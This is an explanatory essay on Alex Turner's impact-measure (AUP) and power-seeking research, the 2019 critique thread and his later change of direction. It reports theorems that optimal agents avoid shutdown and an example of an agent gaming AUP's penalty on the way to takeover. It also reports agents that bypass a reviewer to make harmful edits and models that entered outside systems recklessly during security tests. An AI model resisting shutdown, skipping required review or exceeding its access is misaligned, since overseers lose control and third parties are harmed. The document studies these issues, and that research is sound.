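The main theoretical product of Turner's work concerned power. Writers on AI risk had long held that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Sceptics replied that this projected human drives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the claim into mathematics. They defined the power of a situation s as

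POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

R is one possible reward function, and V\*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect under R, starting from s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting R(s) removes the current reward, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction converts the total into a figure per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. AUP's penalty uses the same quantities but compares them separately for each goal.

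The central argument is that the best policy avoids shutdown for most reward functions, because shutdown is only one of many states in which an agent can end up. Suppose an agent can end up in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. Take any three different rewards and assign them to the states in all six possible ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so the best policy avoids it in the other four. With a thousand other end states, shutdown is best in only one arrangement in 1,001. In the video game Pac-Man, an early death leaves one frozen screen, while survival leaves thousands of possible end states. The optimal player therefore avoids dying immediately for most reward functions, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

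The proofs cover only agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings, though they expected the main conclusions to carry over. The theorems' use of "most" also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. The theorems don't establish when an agent that keeps its own options open will take options away from people.

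That last gap matters most for arguments about catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He concludes that the leading arguments, including Turner's theorems, don't establish the third claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a "kernel of truth" in the idea, and argues that it predicts behaviour better where agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

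Turner had come to doubt the theorems for another reason. In October 2024 he wrote that he was proud of the mathematics, but that his papers had treated reward as the agent's goal. He now regarded reward as a training signal that strengthens some of a network's tendencies and weakens others, so the resulting agent may not want reward. He sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* so that it would stop misleading people about what training produces. The same doubt applies to AUP, which works by changing the reward. A penalty during training doesn't guarantee an agent that wants to have little impact, although the SafeLife results still hold because they record what trained agents did.

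### Side effects in language-model agents

In 2024 Turner also called the early examples "quaint", because a robot running on a language model was unlikely to take a request to clean the room so literally that it smashed the vases. It might still break them by misjudging the effects of its movements. He thought AUP could perhaps teach such agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic, or that users could simply ask them to check.

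In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. It identified recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, as one cause. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An agent can evidently understand an instruction well and still do damage while carrying it out.

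*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes a more controlled test. Two AI agents shared a code repository, and one needed a change to a file that only the other could edit. The request was supposed to go through a reviewer, who was unavailable. The file's owner often made the change anyway, as a favour. The obvious way to make it broke a service belonging to a third team that took no part in the conversation, although a safe way always existed. The experimenters tried penalising harmful favours and, separately, reporting failures back to the agents, with 200 tasks in each condition.

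| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 70.5% |
| Report listing the edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 83.0% |
| Report naming the change at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but the agents also helped less, and the requester's success fell by the same seven percentage points. Reports of the damage reduced harm nearly as much while help increased. The trade-off that Shah expected therefore appeared under the penalty, but it was avoidable in a setting where every task had a safe solution. Choudhury and colleagues ran these comparisons on a single model, GPT-6-Luna, and their penalty targeted one known harm. AUP is meant to work without its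 designer having to know in advance what might break, which is harder.

Other researchers have used a list of permitted actions, instead of the agent's reward, to control side effects. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent and sorts agents' actions into five levels, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can take back, such as sending a document to outsiders. By default, the agent must ask a person before taking any action in the top three levels. Waghmare and Sufi applied this rule to records of earlier runs. In 29 runs, an attacker had hijacked the agent and the harmful action was identifiable. The rule would have stopped that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that required asking before any change would have stopped it in 18. The difference of 11 came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

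The rule didn't reduce the number of interruptions in harmless runs (1,904 against 1,895), and a replay of old records can't show that it prevents damage in practice. Classifying the actions also took human judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 matched the original list, partly because it was unclear whether an action still counts as reversible once someone else has seen the result.

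## What inviting criticism in public achieved

Turner designed his request to favour critics. He asked only for reasons to doubt his research, posted his own objections first, and promised to reply only to clarify, though each of these choices had a drawback.

Turner gave himself five minutes to write his list of objections, which spared readers from repeating the obvious points. He included any objection that he agreed with or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise, but he didn't mark which were which, so readers couldn't tell how much of the pessimism he shared. There is little sign that posting his list first steered the answers that followed. Most of his objections concerned whether a working measure would be useful, while Krakovna, Filan and Turchin mostly doubted that anyone could measure impact in the real world.

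Turner's promise not to argue made it safer to offer intuitions, which he had asked for along with facts. But mistaken objections appeared beside sound ones with nothing to distinguish them. Turner also found the promise hard to keep. He thought Krakovna's worry about air molecules rested on a misreading of AUP, and he answered it directly because he saw no other way to learn why people kept misreading him. He went further with Shah and argued the point, using the example of the painted wall.

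### One side of the argument

Eli Tyre, another LessWrong contributor, objected to the request itself. Someone who searches only for reasons against a position will usually find some, even if the position is sound, so the search biases the result. Tyre proposed building the best case for each side, then having the sides respond to each other for several rounds before deciding which case is stronger.

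The disagreement between Filan and Krakovna over representations shows what the extra rounds could have added. They differed on how much human input a measure needs compared with value learning, and in a second round each would have been asked for evidence on that question. In the thread, their opinions appeared in separate answers, and nobody was responsible for bringing them together.

The problem Tyre raised affected the thread's readers more than Turner. Turner had already spent months making the case for AUP, but he didn't know the critics' reasons, because Habryka had reported widespread pessimism without explaining it. A newcomer who read only the thread would have found one person after another arguing against impact measures. They could not have judged the balance of opinion in the field from this, because Turner had asked for only one side.

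Later in 2019, Matthew Barnett tried to gather the strongest arguments for impact measures in *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*. He hoped this would help explain why some people were more pessimistic than others. But his four uses don't correspond to the objections in the thread, so readers of both posts still had to make Tyre's comparison themselves.

Wei Dai asked Turner for rebuttals so that readers could see which objections still held up. Turner saved these for a series of essays he was already drafting, because he thought his answers would make sense only after a much fuller explanation of AUP. This was a reasonable judgement about how to teach the idea, but it left the objections largely unanswered for months.

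### Readers who had misunderstood AUP

Turner also learned from the thread, without having asked, that several of the people best placed to criticise AUP misunderstood it. They thought it measured changes in the state of the world. He wrote that probably no more than ten of the people he had talked to understood that it didn't. He had explained this repeatedly since 2018, and he now quoted several of those explanations to find out why they had failed.

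One reader replied that only one of the quoted passages suggested a move away from states, and that even that passage did not directly describe AUP. The reader also admitted to missing whole clauses, even when proofreading a friend's paper, and recommended repetition. Turner had suspected that his meaning was less obvious to others than to him, but had "no idea it was that strong".

Krakovna then listed five of Turner's phrases that she found vague, including "overfitting the environment" and "cut out the middleman". She thought the problem was imprecise language rather than a missing idea. TheMajor explained all five on Turner's behalf. Shah said he read the phrases the same way but didn't agree with all of the claims.

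Some of the pessimism in the thread therefore came from Turner's unclear writing rather than from problems with his method. But Krakovna's objection remained after the misreading was cleared up, and she restated it more precisely once she understood AUP better.

### *Reframing Impact* and Turner's estimates in 2020

Turner finished the essays, an illustrated series called *Reframing Impact*, in early 2020, after about 700 hours of work over nine months. He thanked Krakovna, Shah, Demski, TheMajor and Barnett, among others, for their feedback. In a review of his original 2018 post, he wrote that he had spent much of the past year thinking about his mistakes in explaining AUP, and that he meant the series to fix them. One reader who later nominated the series for an award said it let people speak much more precisely about impact.

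Turner also changed the proposal in the series, suggesting a penalty for an agent becoming more able to achieve its own goal, instead of a set of auxiliary goals. This removed the random goals that had prompted Krakovna's worry about air molecules. A commenter objected that an agent that plans perfectly in a fully predictable world never becomes more able to achieve its goal than it already expected to be. Such an agent could take over the world without being penalised.

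Turner answered that he meant power in the everyday sense, in which gaining a lot of money counts as gaining power whether or not the agent expected it. The commenter replied that if everyday meanings were allowed, "be nice" would also count as a solution to alignment. The two continued in private, so readers saw only the result of the discussion, though Dai had wanted them to see which objections survived. Turner reported afterwards that he had been defending only the concept, and that the concept should make readers only slightly more confident that a practical version would work on a superintelligent system.

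Turner ended the series by stating how confident he was in seven claims.

| Claim | Turner's confidence |
|---|---|
| A simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, in agents below human level | 65% |
| For superhuman agents, it is better to penalise gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal than gains in its ability to achieve others | 65% |
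| Badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they reward seeking power | 70% |
| Powerful agents trained on arbitrary rewards generally try to take over the world | 75% |
| If badly chosen goals do lead to catastrophe in that way, penalising gains in power prevents it | 85% |
| People feel an event as impactful when it changes their ability to get what they want | 95% |

Together, the 70% and 85% figures imply about a 60% chance that catastrophe comes from power-seeking and that an ideal penalty on power would prevent it. Turner was much less confident that anyone could write such a penalty as a simple formula.

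In 2019 Turner had asked whether progress on impact measures would help with the core problems of alignment. None of the seven claims answers that question, and he remained doubtful that it would. In 2020 he gave three reasons for not being very excited about using impact measures on advanced AI, all of them from his own five-minute list.

Turner justified continuing the research as "deconfusion", the alignment researcher Nate Soares's term for making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He also wrote that he might change his research focus after finishing his doctorate in about two years, or sooner.

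### The 2022 retrospective

Turner changed focus roughly on that schedule. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he wrote that AUP "is pointless for AGI alignment", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. He was still proud of the SafeLife result, but he thought he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

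A reader asked why AUP was pointless, and Turner answered briefly. He said designers don't know how to turn a reward into stable motives inside a trained system, and if they did, they could probably do much better than build an agent with limited impact. He added that people need AI that does something very important, such as a "pivotal act", a single intervention big enough to change humanity's prospects, and that impact measures probably make a system much less competitive.

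The second and third of these reasons are close to what Turner and Shah wrote in 2019. The first played little part in the thread. Most critics there assumed that an agent would pursue whatever score its designers gave it, and they argued about whether the score was right.

Another researcher defended AUP in the comments, arguing that adding its penalty could make some real systems better aligned and that a tool can be useful without solving every problem. In this researcher's view, AUP looks pointless mainly to someone who expects alignment to depend on a pivotal act. The two positions are compatible, because a penalty that helps an office assistant avoid damage may be no use in a system built to transform the world.

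Krakovna agreed that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment", apart from deconfusion, and said she had stopped working on them too. She disagreed with Turner about the value of his work on power-seeking. He had suggested imagining someone saying in hindsight that alignment might not have been solved without that work. He thought this sounded implausible, though he added that it is easy to belittle any research by reframing it this way. Krakovna found it plausible, because other researchers might build on his definitions to design systems without incentives to seek power. She also often referred colleagues at DeepMind to the paper on power-seeking, because machine-learning researchers found a formal conference paper more persuasive than older essays.

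### Whether the thread changed his mind

Given the order of events, the thread is unlikely to have caused Turner's change of course. Later in 2019, in a comment on Barnett's post, he wrote that many people seemed "wildly underexcited" about the research. He had already listed his doubts about applying it before anyone replied to the thread. Some of the readers' objections were also familiar to him. A commenter on his 2018 post had raised the conflict between objectivity, safety and usefulness that Shah pressed in 2019.

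Turner himself credits ideas he met in the spring of 2022 through Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. Pope asked why neuroscientists, who know how the brain's reward system works, don't stimulate their own. Evolution never prepared people for that temptation, yet most don't want to give in to it. Pope thought that understanding how people come to have such stable values might show how to give them to AI systems. Within days Turner suspected that this was broadly right, and noticed that he had been suppressing the thought because optimism didn't seem sceptical enough. He saw about a 5% chance that it marked a fairly short path to solving alignment, and decided that this was worth a 95% chance of looking a little silly.

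As Turner grew more hopeful about this approach, he grew less hopeful about AUP and several other methods, although his new understanding "didn't seem to present any specific objections" to them. He suspected that he had clung to the older methods because he didn't want to admit how confused he was, and that a new source of hope made the admission bearable. If he is right, more objections in 2019 would probably have made little difference, because he was not short of them. His retrospective doesn't mention the thread, but it is his own later account of his motives, so it can't rule out a slow effect from the thread.

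Turner welcomed criticism, but he also wrote that in his early years he worried about upvotes and winning arguments, and dreaded a comment that would "tear everything down". When a respected person wrote something confusing, he assumed that he had misread it. Pope described a similar pressure in the comments, writing that someone who thinks a higher-status person has made a simple mistake may assume that the person is right, or may describe the mistake as something more complicated to avoid giving offence. Inviting criticism does not remove either habit in the person who asks or in those who answer.

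Another commenter thought Turner was too hard on himself, because a new doctoral student who is confused by a paper has usually misunderstood it. It therefore makes sense for a student to defer at first and to defer less as they learn more. If so, the change in 2022 was partly the normal move from student to independent researcher.

Filan, one of the critics in the thread, gave Turner the advice he most regretted not taking. At Berkeley in the summer of 2019, Filan suggested that Turner put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt uncomfortable because he wouldn't have known where problems such as embedded agency belonged in it. He told himself that he should read more papers first, which he later called a rationalisation, and went back to proving theorems, which had clear boundaries and felt good to finish.

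Filan's exercise of drawing the whole picture was more demanding than the thread. Turner could collect objections to impact measures while continuing to work on them. For the exercise, he would have had to say what else must go right before an impact measure helps anyone, and then ask whether he should work on one of those things instead.

### Experiments on invited dissent

Psychologists have tested whether it matters if critics believe their own criticism, usually by comparing sincere critics with devil's advocates, who are assigned to disagree. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, describes two such experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

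In the first experiment, groups of four people sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each chose the victim's compensation from eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages that appeared to come from the others were scripted. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

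Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they had started with.

The second experiment tested whether a better devil's advocate would do as well as a sincere dissenter. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three versions of the role. The group either did not know what the advocate believed, knew the advocate disagreed with the assigned position, or knew the advocate agreed with it. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with identical scripted arguments, and then each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. Only sincere dissent increased the number and quality of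 the solutions. Even an advocate known to believe the assigned argument had no such effect, apparently because the others knew the experimenter had asked for the argument.

Turner's thread mixed sincere criticism with devil's advocacy. His own five-minute list included objections he didn't hold. Dai and Demski seem to have meant what they wrote. It is harder to tell with others, because Turner had asked for the best reasons for pessimism, and readers could supply one without being pessimists. Vaniver, for instance, offered an objection but still favoured the research. The experiments suggest that the request would have worked better if Turner had asked people which objections had changed their own choice of work.

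The comparison is limited because Nemeth and colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, not whether people reached the right decision. They also counted over a single session, whereas Turner's choice played out over three years, and no participant in the experiments had a career stake in the answer.

### Finding errors and judging a research direction

Criticism can quickly settle whether a particular claim is wrong. A commenter on Turner's 2018 proposal pointed out that one of his proofs was unclear and gave a simple construction that established the result. Another imagined an agent that is 100 steps away from seizing control and builds a device to slow itself down. Whenever the agent acts, the device sets it back one step. Each step of the plan then brings the agent no closer to control than doing nothing would, so the proposal's formula does not penalize the plan. Anyone who knows the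 formula can check this argument, whatever they think of impact measures, and Turner could respond by changing the formula.

Whether to spend years on impact measures depends on what advanced AI will look like, whether developers will accept a penalty that makes their systems less useful, and what else the researcher could do. Two people can agree on every theorem and still disagree about all of these, as Turner and Krakovna did about power-seeking in 2022.

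For the same reason, a researcher who can answer every objection may still be on the wrong path. In *leogao's Shortform*, the AI researcher leogao recalls defending a claim with a reply to every counterargument, and being confused when people remained unconvinced. The claim later turned out to be wrong, and the doubters had been relying on sound rules of thumb that they could not turn into a specific refutation. Dai's rebuttals and Tyre's rounds of argument would have exposed bad objections to AUP, but they would have helped less in assessing a doubt like Habryka's, which rested largely on a general sense that the work would not lead to much.
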